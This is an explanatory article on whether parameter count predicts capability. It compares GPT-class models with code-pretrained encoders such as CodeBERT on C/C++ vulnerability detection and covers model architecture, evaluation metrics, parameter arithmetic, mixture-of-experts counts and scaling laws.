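# Parameter count as a proxy for capability: GPT-class models compared with code-pretrained encoders

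## The two kinds of model and the task they were compared on

Parameter count, the number of adjustable values in a neural network, is the usual measure of a model's size. Many people also treat it as a rough measure of capability, because larger language models have generally done better than smaller ones. One comparison did not fit this pattern. In *ChatGPT for Vulnerability Detection, Classification, and Repair*, Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship model, which C and C++ functions contained security flaws. GPT-4 did far worse than a model of about 120 million parameters trained specifically for that task, although they put GPT-4 at 1.7 trillion parameters, roughly 14,000 times as many.

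But the two models differ in more than size. They come from different families, they were prepared for the task differently, and the gap between their scores depends heavily on the underlying data.

### Encoders and decoders

The University of Washington's *UW researchers answer common questions about language models like ChatGPT* (2024) defines a parameter as a value in the model's mathematical function that training can adjust. A language model is a very long calculation on text, mostly multiplication and addition, and the parameters are the numbers it multiplies and adds with. Training changes them a little at a time to improve the model's predictions.

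Both kinds of model are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (a variable name such as `temp_flag` may become three tokens), and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, or vector, for every token, using a step called attention to mix in information from other tokens.

The two families differ in which tokens each token can attend to. In an encoder, each token attends to the whole input, while in a decoder it attends only to itself and the tokens before it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced one of the best-known encoders in *BERT* and deliberately made its smaller version the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model, a decoder. Apart from the restriction on attention, the two networks were nearly identical.

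The restriction determines what each can train on. A decoder learns to predict the next token. Li, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, write the objective as choosing the parameters that maximise, summed over every position i in the training text,

log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₙ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is the token at position i and n is the number of earlier tokens the model can take into account. An encoder cannot usefully learn this way. Its attention runs in both directions, so each token would indirectly "see itself" and the prediction would be trivial. Devlin and colleagues therefore hid 15% of the tokens at random and trained the network to recover them. The quantity to maximise becomes

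log P(uᵢ | the sequence with its gaps)

summed over the hidden tokens only. Suppose a C program contains the call `free(ptr)` and the next line uses `ptr` again. A decoder has to predict the `ptr` inside the brackets from the code above it. An encoder can also use the line below.

The two kinds of model also differ in how much input they accept, though this is due more to when they were built and on what budget than to their design. The early code encoders accept at most 512 tokens. The limits for the GPT models that Li and colleagues tested range from 16,000 tokens for GPT-3.5 to 400,000 for GPT-5 Mini.

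The two kinds of model also differ in their output. An encoder returns a vector for each token, plus one for a special marker at the start of the input, which serves as a summary of the whole. These vectors represent the text and are of little use until something turns them into an answer. A decoder returns a probability for every possible next token. Software generates text by picking a token, appending it to the input and running the model again.

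None of this depends on size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, a decoder with 175 billion parameters, along with a series of smaller versions. The smallest had 125 million parameters, 12 layers and vectors 768 numbers long, which is almost exactly the build of the code encoders.

### Three encoders trained on code

CodeBERT is the common ancestor of the encoders compared here. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020) started with the architecture and weights of RoBERTa, an encoder trained on ordinary text, and continued its training on functions from GitHub, about 2.1 million with documentation and 6.4 million without. The model learned to recover hidden tokens, as BERT does, and to tell original tokens from plausible substitutes inserted by a simple auxiliary model. The functions were in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby, but not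 in C or C++, the languages of the vulnerability test.

*GraphCodeBERT* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2020) starts from CodeBERT's weights and adds information about where values come from. In the statement `v = max_value - min_value`, the value of `v` comes from the other two variables, even if the variables are badly named. The model receives each function together with a graph of such links, known as the function's data flow. The researchers hid the links of a random fifth of the variables and trained the model to restore them. They also trained it to match each variable in the graph to the place in the code where it occurs.

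PDBERT, from Liu, Tang and colleagues (2024) in *Pre-training by Predicting Program Dependencies for Vulnerability Analysis Tasks*, is the model aimed most directly at security. It also started from CodeBERT's weights, but was then trained further on 1.9 million C and C++ functions. Given only the source text, the model had to predict which statements depend on which conditions (control dependencies) and which uses of a variable depend on which earlier definitions (data dependencies). Joern, a program-analysis tool, supplied the right answers. Liu and colleagues explain the choice with use-after-free, a flaw in which a program releases memory and then keeps using it. To find one, a model has to detect that the released variable appears again (a data dependency) and that the later statement can run after the release (a control dependency).

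All three have about 125 million parameters and the 512-token limit. Liu and colleagues truncated functions that exceeded it. Over 83% of the functions in their C and C++ test set fit within the limit. In the rest, a flaw near the end could be cut from the input.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

All the training described so far is pre-training, which uses large amounts of text or code that nobody has labelled by hand. When the model predicts a hidden or next token, the correct answer is already in the text or code. For PDBERT's dependencies, Joern supplied the answers. Pre-training gives a model broad statistical knowledge of code but does not train it for a specific task.

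Fine-tuning resumes training from the pre-trained weights, using labelled examples of a single task, and changes the weights further. Brown and colleagues report that it typically requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user describes the task in words, and the model continues the text. Prompting is called zero-shot when the prompt contains no worked examples, one-shot when it contains one, and few-shot when it contains several, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that prompting lets one model serve many tasks without the computation needed to update it for each.

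Here is a small function with a classic flaw:

```c
void greet(const char *name) {
    char buf[16];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", buf);
}
```

`buf` holds 16 characters, including the one that marks the end of the text. `strcpy` copies all of `name`, whatever its length, so a name longer than 15 characters overwrites neighbouring memory.

Before CodeBERT can judge `greet`, an engineer fine-tunes it on thousands of functions labelled vulnerable or not. The recipe of Devlin and colleagues adds only an output layer, which turns the summary vector into one score per label. With two labels and a vector of 768 numbers, that layer has 1,536 weights, compared with 125 million in the rest of the model, and training adjusts them all together. The engineer then submits the text of `greet` without instructions. The model returns a probability, say 0.97 for "vulnerable", and anything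 above a chosen cut-off counts as an alarm.

A GPT-class model is prompted without a training step and replies with a word. Li and colleagues told each model that it was a code security expert, asked, "Is the following function vulnerable? Please answer Yes or No", and pasted in the function. Their few-shot prompt also included four solved examples, which were two functions, each shown before and after its repair.

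By the time of the test, the encoder's weights have been tuned on thousands of labelled functions, while the GPT-class model has only a question and perhaps four examples for this task. But the fine-tuned encoder can do only this task, so it still returns two scores when asked to repair `greet`.

Researchers tend to fine-tune encoders and prompt decoders, largely out of habit and partly because users reach most of the largest models through a company's interface, without access to the weights. Brown and colleagues noted that GPT-3 could in principle be fine-tuned too, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned decoders of up to 34 billion parameters for this task.

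### Deciding whether a function is vulnerable

Function-level vulnerability detection is a yes-or-no question about the text of one function, without the rest of the program. If every caller of `greet` first checks the length of the name, nobody can exploit the flaw, but neither model is shown the callers.

To train and test detectors, researchers need many functions already labeled as vulnerable or not, and having experts read code is expensive. For Devign, a well-known dataset, three security researchers sorted code changes by hand, which took about 600 hours according to *DIVERSEVUL* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023). For most other datasets of real code, researchers infer the labels from security fixes. Developers record a fix as a commit, a saved edit to the project's code, and a public bug report or vulnerability database often links to it.

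Chen and colleagues collected 7,514 such commits from 797 projects and used a rule to label the functions in the files they touched. A function that a commit changed counts as vulnerable in its old version and non-vulnerable in its new one. Functions that the commit left alone count as non-vulnerable. If a developer repaired `greet` by replacing `strcpy` with a copy that stops at 16 characters, the dataset would gain two nearly identical functions with opposite labels. The rule is easy to apply at scale, but it mislabels any harmless function that a developer tidied up in the same commit.

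It also yields far more negatives than positives. The base rate, or share of functions that are vulnerable, was 5.4% in Chen and colleagues' dataset (18,945 of 349,437), 2.5% in the test set that Li and colleagues gathered from 2023 and 2024 commits, and about 46% in Devign.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector goes through 1,000 functions, of which 50 are vulnerable, a base rate of 5%. The numbers are invented:

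| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not vulnerable | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 895 out of 1,000, or 89.5%. A detector that never flags anything would do better, at 95%.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 40 of 135, or 30%. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector catches: 40 of 50, or 80%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

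F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to 43%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a detector cannot make up for poor precision with excellent recall.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the true negative rate, which is the share of harmless functions that the detector does not flag. Here that rate is 855 of 950, or 90%, so balanced accuracy is 85%. Li and colleagues made it their main measure because it penalizes a bias towards either answer equally. The detector that never flags anything gets 50%, as does random guessing.

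Seven in ten of these alarms are false, so few people would want to use the tool despite its balanced accuracy of 85%. Chen and colleagues point out that a project may contain tens of thousands of functions, so wrongly flagging even a few per cent of them means hundreds of false alarms, more than most analysts would be willing to go through.

The base rate changes precision and F1 but not balanced accuracy. If the same detector, with 80% recall and a 90% true negative rate, is run on 1,000 functions of which 500 are vulnerable, it raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones. Precision rises from 30% to 89% and F1 from 43% to 84%, while balanced accuracy stays at 85%. The detector is no better than before, but the set has more vulnerable functions and fewer harmless ones. A detector that flags every function would score an F1 of 67% on this set, against 9.5% on the set with 50 vulnerable functions.

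## How parameters are counted and how large the gap is

Anyone who knows a transformer's dimensions can calculate its parameter count. For CodeBERT, the result is about 125 million, which matches the published figure. OpenAI has never released GPT-4's dimensions, so nobody outside the company can check the GPT-4 count used in the 14,000-fold ratio. Estimates for GPT-3.5 differ by a factor of 25.

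### Counting CodeBERT

Feng and colleagues built on RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, lists a model built on CodeBERT with a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, a width of 768 (the length of its vectors), 12 layers, and 514 input positions.

The first block of parameters is the embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for its input before the first layer. Each of the 50,265 tokens in the vocabulary has a vector of 768 numbers, for a total of 38.6 million parameters. A much smaller table has one vector for each input position, so the model can use the order of the tokens. Two of the 514 positions are reserved, which limits the input to 512 tokens.

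Each layer has two parts. The attention part multiplies every token's vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The model compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to calculate how much of each token's value to mix in, and a fourth matrix recombines the result. All four matrices are 768 by 768. The feed-forward part handles one token at a time. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072 and shrinks it back, which takes two matrices of 768 by 3,072.

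| Part of CodeBERT | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,265 × 768 | 38,603,520 |
| Position embeddings | 514 × 768 | 394,752 |
| Small extras in the embeddings | 3 × 768 | 2,304 |
| Attention, per layer | 4 × (768 × 768 + 768) | 2,362,368 |
| Feed-forward, per layer | 2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768 | 4,722,432 |
| Scaling factors, per layer | 4 × 768 | 3,072 |
| All 12 layers | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
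| Final layer for the summary vector | 768 × 768 + 768 | 590,592 |
| Total | | 124,645,632 |

The stray 768s and 3,072s are constants that the model adds after each multiplication.

The file size gives a separate check on the parameter count. The weights on Microsoft's *codebert-base* page take up 499 megabytes, and each weight is a 32-bit number, or four bytes, so the model has just under 125 million parameters.

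Published parameter counts for the same model vary slightly. *PTM4Tag+* (2024), a study of automatic tagging for programming questions, lists CodeBERT at 128 million, while Fu and colleagues report 120 million for AIBugHunter, the fine-tuned tool they compared with GPT-4. Differences of this size do not affect the comparison. *PTM4Tag+* also describes a second CodeBERT, from Hugging Face, with six layers and 84 million parameters. This version has half the layers but about two thirds of the parameters, because its embedding table is the same size.

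### Counting GPT-3

In larger models the embeddings hardly matter and a shortcut works. Call the width d and the number of layers L. Attention takes 4d² parameters per layer. The feed-forward part is four times as wide as the rest in both CodeBERT and GPT-3, so its two matrices take 2 × d × 4d, or 8d². The whole model therefore has roughly

12 × L × d²

parameters, plus embeddings.

Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Each layer has about 12 × 12,288² parameters, or 1.81 billion, which is more than 14 times as many as the whole of CodeBERT. The 96 layers together have 173.9 billion. Embeddings for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens add 0.6 billion, for a total of roughly 174.6 billion, close to the published 175 billion.

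GPT-3 is 16 times as wide as CodeBERT and has eight times as many layers, so its layers contain 16² × 8 = 2,048 times as many parameters. Its total parameter count is only 1,400 times as large because embeddings, which grow in proportion to the width rather than its square, make up 31% of CodeBERT and less than half a per cent of GPT-3. Which ratio to use depends on whether one wants to count embeddings. Brown and colleagues left them out when they plotted prediction error against training compute.

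### Total and active parameters

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning every layer applies all its weights to every token. Most of the largest open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, are now mixture-of-experts models. These replace the single feed-forward part of a layer with many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small routing function picks a few experts for each token, and the others are not used for that token. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, describes this as the main way that production systems separate a model's capacity from the compute needed to run it.

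Such a model has two parameter counts. Total parameters are all the weights it stores, and active parameters are those it uses to process any one token.

A.X K2, a model developed under a Korean government programme, shows how much the number of parameters a model stores can differ from the number it uses for each token. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), it has 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 256 experts, each with an inner width of 2,048. Each token goes through eight of these experts, plus one that all tokens share. Recent models usually build an expert from three matrices instead of two, which here gives 3 × 7,168 × 2,048, or 44 million parameters per expert. A layer therefore stores 257 experts, or 11.3 billion parameters, and uses nine of them, or 0.4 billion, for each token.

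If 60 of the layers work this way, the experts have about 679 billion parameters stored and 24 billion used. The published figures are 688 billion in total and 33 billion active. Both leave about 9 billion for attention, embeddings and everything else, so the calculated and published figures are consistent.

The previous version, A.X K1, had 192 experts. Increasing this to 256 added a third more stored experts but left the active parameter count at 33 billion, because each token still went through the same number of experts.

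The total parameter count determines how much memory a machine needs to hold the model, and it is the better guide to how much the model could have learned in training. The active count determines the computation per token, which is roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter.

Developers publish both total and active parameter counts. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese laboratory, lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for V4 Pro, and 285 billion and 13 billion for the smaller V4 Flash. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, lists 2.8 trillion and 104 billion on its *Kimi K3* model card. The successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in October 2026, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same total. The journalist 问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that about 104 billion are again active. For GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai,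 the arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) gives 753 billion total and roughly 40 billion active parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion | 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 285 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
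| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | about 40 billion | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | about 104 billion | 3.7% |

Which of two models is larger can depend on whether you count the parameters stored or the parameters used per token. DeepSeek V4 Pro stores nine times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses just over a quarter as many for each token. V4 Flash and Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model, do about the same amount of computation per token, but V4 Flash stores six times as many parameters.

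### Where the GPT figures come from

Fu and colleagues cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) for the figure of 1.7 trillion parameters, but the figure does not appear there. OpenAI wrote in the report that it would give no further details about the architecture, "including model size", because of competition and the safety implications of such models.

Outsiders made the published estimates, and the early ones were rough. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) appeared in the same month as OpenAI's report. It uses the only relevant graph OpenAI had published, which showed prediction error falling with scale, and assumes that an earlier formula linking error to size still held. This implies a model of around 17 trillion parameters, ten times the figure that later became common. Training it would have taken some 28 trillion tokens,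 about 60 times the amount available for GPT-3. The researchers suspected a mixture-of-experts model instead.

In June 2023 the programmer George Hotz said in a podcast interview that GPT-4 consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each. That multiplies out to 1.76 trillion, and it is probably the origin of the 1.7 trillion. A month later the newsletter SemiAnalysis reported 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion that all tokens share, or 1.8 trillion in all. By its account two experts work on any one token, which makes about 277 billion active parameters. OpenAI has confirmed neither version. The higher figure still circulates without a source, for example in the newsletter by scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

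The parameter count for gpt-3.5-turbo, the other model that Fu and colleagues tested, is less reliable. They give 175 billion and cite the GPT-3 paper, but GPT-3 is a 2020 model, and OpenAI never said that gpt-3.5-turbo was the same size.

There is evidence from the model's own output that it was far smaller. At its last step, a decoder multiplies a vector of d numbers, where d is its width, by a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces a list of scores, one per token. The list may be 100,000 numbers long, but every possible list is a weighted sum of the same d lists. An outsider can therefore find d by collecting many lists and counting how many are linearly independent. The count rises with each new list until it reaches d, and then it stops.

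In 2024, Matthew Finlayson and two colleagues at the University of Southern California estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo has a width of about 4,096, after reconstructing full lists of token probabilities from the limited output of OpenAI's API. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the exact width by a related method at about the same time, but left the number out of their paper at OpenAI's request.

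Width narrows the range of possible parameter counts but does not determine the total. At a width of 4,096, the formula above gives 201 million parameters per layer. Open dense models of that width tend to have about 32 layers, which gives roughly 7 billion parameters with embeddings, the figure Finlayson and colleagues inferred. To reach 175 billion at that width, a dense model would need about 870 layers, nine times as many as GPT-3. A mixture-of-experts model could have a much larger total, because the method cannot detect how many experts are inactive.

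Li and colleagues list 7 billion parameters for gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the version from January 2024. Fu and colleagues ran their tests in 2023, and OpenAI has used the same name for several models, so the model they tested may have been a different size. Li and colleagues give no size for GPT-4o Mini or GPT-5 Mini.

Here is the ratio to CodeBERT's 125 million under each assumption:

| Assumption | Parameters | Multiple of CodeBERT |
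|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, total, as Fu and colleagues give it | 1.7 trillion | 13,600 |
| GPT-4, total, as SemiAnalysis reported it | 1.8 trillion | 14,400 |
| GPT-4, active, as SemiAnalysis reported it | about 277 billion | about 2,200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, if it is the size of GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,400 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, inferred from its width | about 7 billion | 56 |

The uncertainty matters little for GPT-4, since a factor of 2,200 is still a very large gap, but it matters a good deal for gpt-3.5-turbo. If gpt-3.5-turbo has 7 billion parameters, it is the same size as CodeLlama-7B and Mistral-7B, which are among the smallest open decoders that Li and colleagues tested, and a poor score from it would be weak evidence about what very large models can do.

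Outsiders still have to guess the size of the leading closed models. The arrowtsx.dev post conservatively estimates that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have one to two trillion parameters, but gives no basis for the figure. Researchers can also estimate an undisclosed parameter count from how many obscure facts a model recalls, a method that relies on the link between parameter count and stored knowledge.

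### What an equal count leaves out

Even if every model's size were known, two models with the same number of parameters could still differ in ways that matter for a comparison, such as how they were trained. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication 虎嗅, reports that Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro from K3 by putting more compute into post-training, without new pre-training or added parameters. The model's score on an index of general ability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from about 44 to about 55.

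**Numerical precision.** Developers can store each parameter with more or fewer bits. CodeBERT's file uses 32 bits per parameter. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot AI model with a trillion parameters, uses four bits for most of its weights. According to its model card, the developers simulated the coarse rounding in the later stages of training and doubled the speed without loss of quality. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the download took 594 gigabytes, against 1.03 terabytes for the earlier Kimi K2, which has the same number of parameters, and he attributed the difference to the four-bit format.

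K2 Thinking therefore has 8,000 times as many parameters as CodeBERT but takes up only about 1,200 times as much space. CodeBERT uses 32 bits per weight, eight times as many as K2 Thinking, but its weights don't necessarily hold eight times as much information. If a trillion-parameter model works well with four bits per weight, many of CodeBERT's 32 are probably unnecessary.

**Shared embeddings.** A language model needs a table of token vectors at the input and one of the same shape at the output to turn its final vector into a score for every token. Many models use the same table for both. GPT-3 Small, the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-3, either shares its table or was counted as if it did. Its 12 layers have 85 million parameters and its position table has 1.6 million, so one token table of 38.6 million brings the total to 125 million. Two separate tables would bring it to about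 164 million, almost a third more, with no extra layers.

A larger vocabulary also raises the parameter count. A.X K2 has a vocabulary of 163,840 tokens, and one token table for it takes 1.17 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as all of CodeBERT.

Developers also attach helper modules. NVIDIA's *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026) page lists the August 2026 release of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.65 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion in April. The newer version adds a module for speculative decoding, in which a small network drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. The module speeds up the output but is not meant to improve it. It may account for the extra 50 billion parameters, or the two figures may be rounded differently.

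**Input length.** A model's input limit has little effect on its parameter count. CodeBERT's position table accounts for 0.3% of its weights, so doubling its input limit would have added about 400,000 parameters, though it would also have required much more computation because attention compares every token with every other. Many newer models calculate positions with a formula and need no table. DeepSeek V4 accepts a million tokens, nearly 2,000 times CodeBERT's limit. Input length can matter more than parameter count for finding flaws in code, because CodeBERT cannot process the end of a function that exceeds its limit.

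Parameter count measures a single pass through the network, but models differ in how many passes they make. CodeBERT makes one per function, while a decoder makes one per token it writes. Answering just "Yes" therefore takes a decoder very little compute, but a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, may make thousands of passes.

The arrowtsx.dev post describes a trick question about Python that asks for something technically impossible. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 7,700 tokens of reasoning and got it wrong, while GLM-5.2 wrote 799 and recognised the problem. V4 Pro has only about 1.2 times as many active parameters as GLM-5.2, and about twice as many total parameters. Measured as active parameters multiplied by reasoning tokens, however, V4 Pro did about 12 times as much work on the question. The extra work did not help here, but one question cannot rank two models.

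## What more parameters buy in pre-training

Researchers measure how well pre-training has worked by testing a decoder's next-token predictions on text it has not seen. The model's loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave each one, so a lower loss is better. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the actual next token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%. The loss never reaches zero, because the earlier words in a text don't fully determine the next one.

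A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's pre-training loss from its size, its amount of training text or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). These laws are the best evidence on what extra parameters do, though researchers have revised them several times.

### The laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained decoders with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When a model had plenty of text and trained until it nearly stopped improving, its loss followed a power law:

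L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding embeddings, and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³ that depends on how the text is split into tokens. Each doubling of N cuts the loss by about 5% (a factor of 2^−0.076), whatever the starting size. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size.

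Kaplan and colleagues fitted similar laws for text and compute, and worked out how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and text. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and train on 1.8 times as much text. Developers mostly followed this pattern. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

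The advice turned out to be wrong, largely because of a detail of the method. Training adjusts the weights in steps whose size, the learning rate, shrinks towards the end of a planned run. Kaplan and colleagues gave all their models the same schedule and read off the loss for shorter runs partway through. At that point the steps were still large, so the loss was worse than a run planned to be that short would have reached. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, matched the schedule to the length of each run. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted

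L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, this time including embeddings, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect model would still have because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

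The loss terms for parameters and training tokens add, so a model trained on too little text gains little from more parameters. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at about the same rate, in practice about 20 tokens per parameter.

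### A smaller model that beat a larger one

By this formula Gopher was far too large for its budget, and the best size was somewhere between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with the compute that Gopher had used. Putting both models into the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
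| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| Compute, 6 × N × D | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Unpredictable part, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited text, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fits a scaling law which predicts that cutting Gopher's parameters to a quarter, as Chinchilla does, raises the loss by 0.03, while Chinchilla's extra training text lowers it by 0.09. The law attributes only 0.052 of Gopher's loss to its limited size, so even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a slightly higher predicted loss than Chinchilla.

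The trained models' results supported this, as Chinchilla outperformed Gopher despite having fewer parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also predicted code from GitHub better, with a loss per byte about 11% lower than Gopher's. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the loss figures may overstate Chinchilla's advantage, because a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have already seen some of the test text. They put more weight on the exam results, which also favor Chinchilla.

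The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter only minimises the loss for a fixed training budget. The ratio is nevertheless often quoted as a rule for every model. A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more tokens per parameter, because it is cheaper to run.

The formula can also be applied to a gap like the one between CodeBERT and GPT-4. The loss from limited size is 0.72 for a decoder with 125 million parameters and 0.03 for one with 1.7 trillion. With unlimited text, the predicted total losses are 2.41 and 1.72, so the typical probability of the actual next token doubles from 9% to 18%. This is a rough guide at best, because the larger model is about 100 times the size of any used to fit the formula, and CodeBERT is an encoder, whose loss on hidden tokens is a different quantity.

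### Lower loss and better answers

Scaling laws predict next-token error. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) notes that people use the word "scaling" loosely, and that it has at various times meant more parameters, more compute, more or better data, and longer reasoning. The essay considers a law well established only for how the number of parameters and the amount of text affect loss, when the kind of text is held fixed and loss is measured on that same kind of text.

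A lower loss usually goes with better task scores, as it did for Chinchilla, but not on every task. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues also had both models write 25,000 passages without a prompt. The average toxicity scores were nearly the same, 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, although Chinchilla predicted text better.

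A lower loss also does not necessarily make a model better at vulnerability detection. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a function such as `greet` are type names, brackets and semicolons. A model can get much better at predicting those without getting any better at detecting that `strcpy` ignores the size of `buf`. The effect of model size on specialised tasks like this therefore has to be measured on the tasks themselves.

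### When the text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed fresh text throughout training, and their runs covered less than one epoch (a full pass through the dataset). Compute has since grown faster than the supply of good text, so developers increasingly train on the same text for several epochs.

At 20 tokens per parameter, a dataset of 5 trillion tokens calls for a model with 250 billion parameters, and extra compute does not change that. Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, came to a different result in November 2026. They trained transformers on datasets of fixed size, varying the size of the model and the number of epochs, and found that the best model size keeps growing as the compute budget grows. Their formula for the loss is

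L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

U is the number of different tokens in the dataset, R the number of epochs, N the size of one model and M the number of models whose predictions are averaged. The other letters are fitted constants.

The first three terms are the 2022 law, with U × R as the number of tokens seen. The fourth is a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of its training text and does worse on new text. The penalty is zero for a single epoch, because R − 1 is then zero, and it grows with each repetition and with the size of the model relative to the dataset. The last term is the gain from ensembling, or averaging the predictions of several models. The factor (1 − 1/M) is 0 for one model, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten, so the gain levels off as models are added.

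The fourth term appears to count against large models, but weight decay weakens its effect by pulling every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to memorise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), who introduced the penalty term in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that strong weight decay shrank its coefficient by about 70%. They also found that repeating the text eventually does harm, and that the compute is then better spent on a larger model. But they held weight decay fixed across scales, and Vegesna and colleagues point out that laws of that kind predict that the loss on a fixed dataset eventually rises with more compute. Vegesna and colleagues instead fitted rules for raising weight decay with model size and number of epochs. With those rules and ensembling, the loss kept falling.

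The most striking figure from Vegesna and colleagues is for 5 trillion tokens and a budget of 10²⁹ operations, more than 170,000 times Gopher's. Their formula gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as the 2022 rule, or well over a quadrillion, summed across every model in the ensemble. They checked their rules for weight decay and learning rate at up to 16 times the compute they had fitted, and the loss stayed within 0.01 of the best they could find. Those checks support the direction of the result, but they give little support to a figure so far beyond the tested range. One of the weight-decay fits, for example, used a dataset of 50 million tokens, a hundred-thousandth of the 5 trillion.

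Some theory supports the general pattern. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) derives from a simplified model that the 2022 way of dividing compute works for small budgets but breaks down once the model size it selects is comparable to the dataset size. Stopping at the right time and ensembling then start to matter.

But larger models may not be the most efficient way to use the extra compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tests networks that run their input through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. On repeated text, networks with more loops reached the same loss as larger models with carefully tuned weight decay, while using 2.2 times less compute. On fresh text, reusing weights was not worthwhile.

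The best parameter count for a given dataset depends on the compute budget and the training recipe, and a developer can substitute one for another. Code encoders such as PDBERT have limited text to train on. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies encoders and decoders together and looks for the lowest loss that each combination of model size and amount of unique text can reach with unlimited compute.

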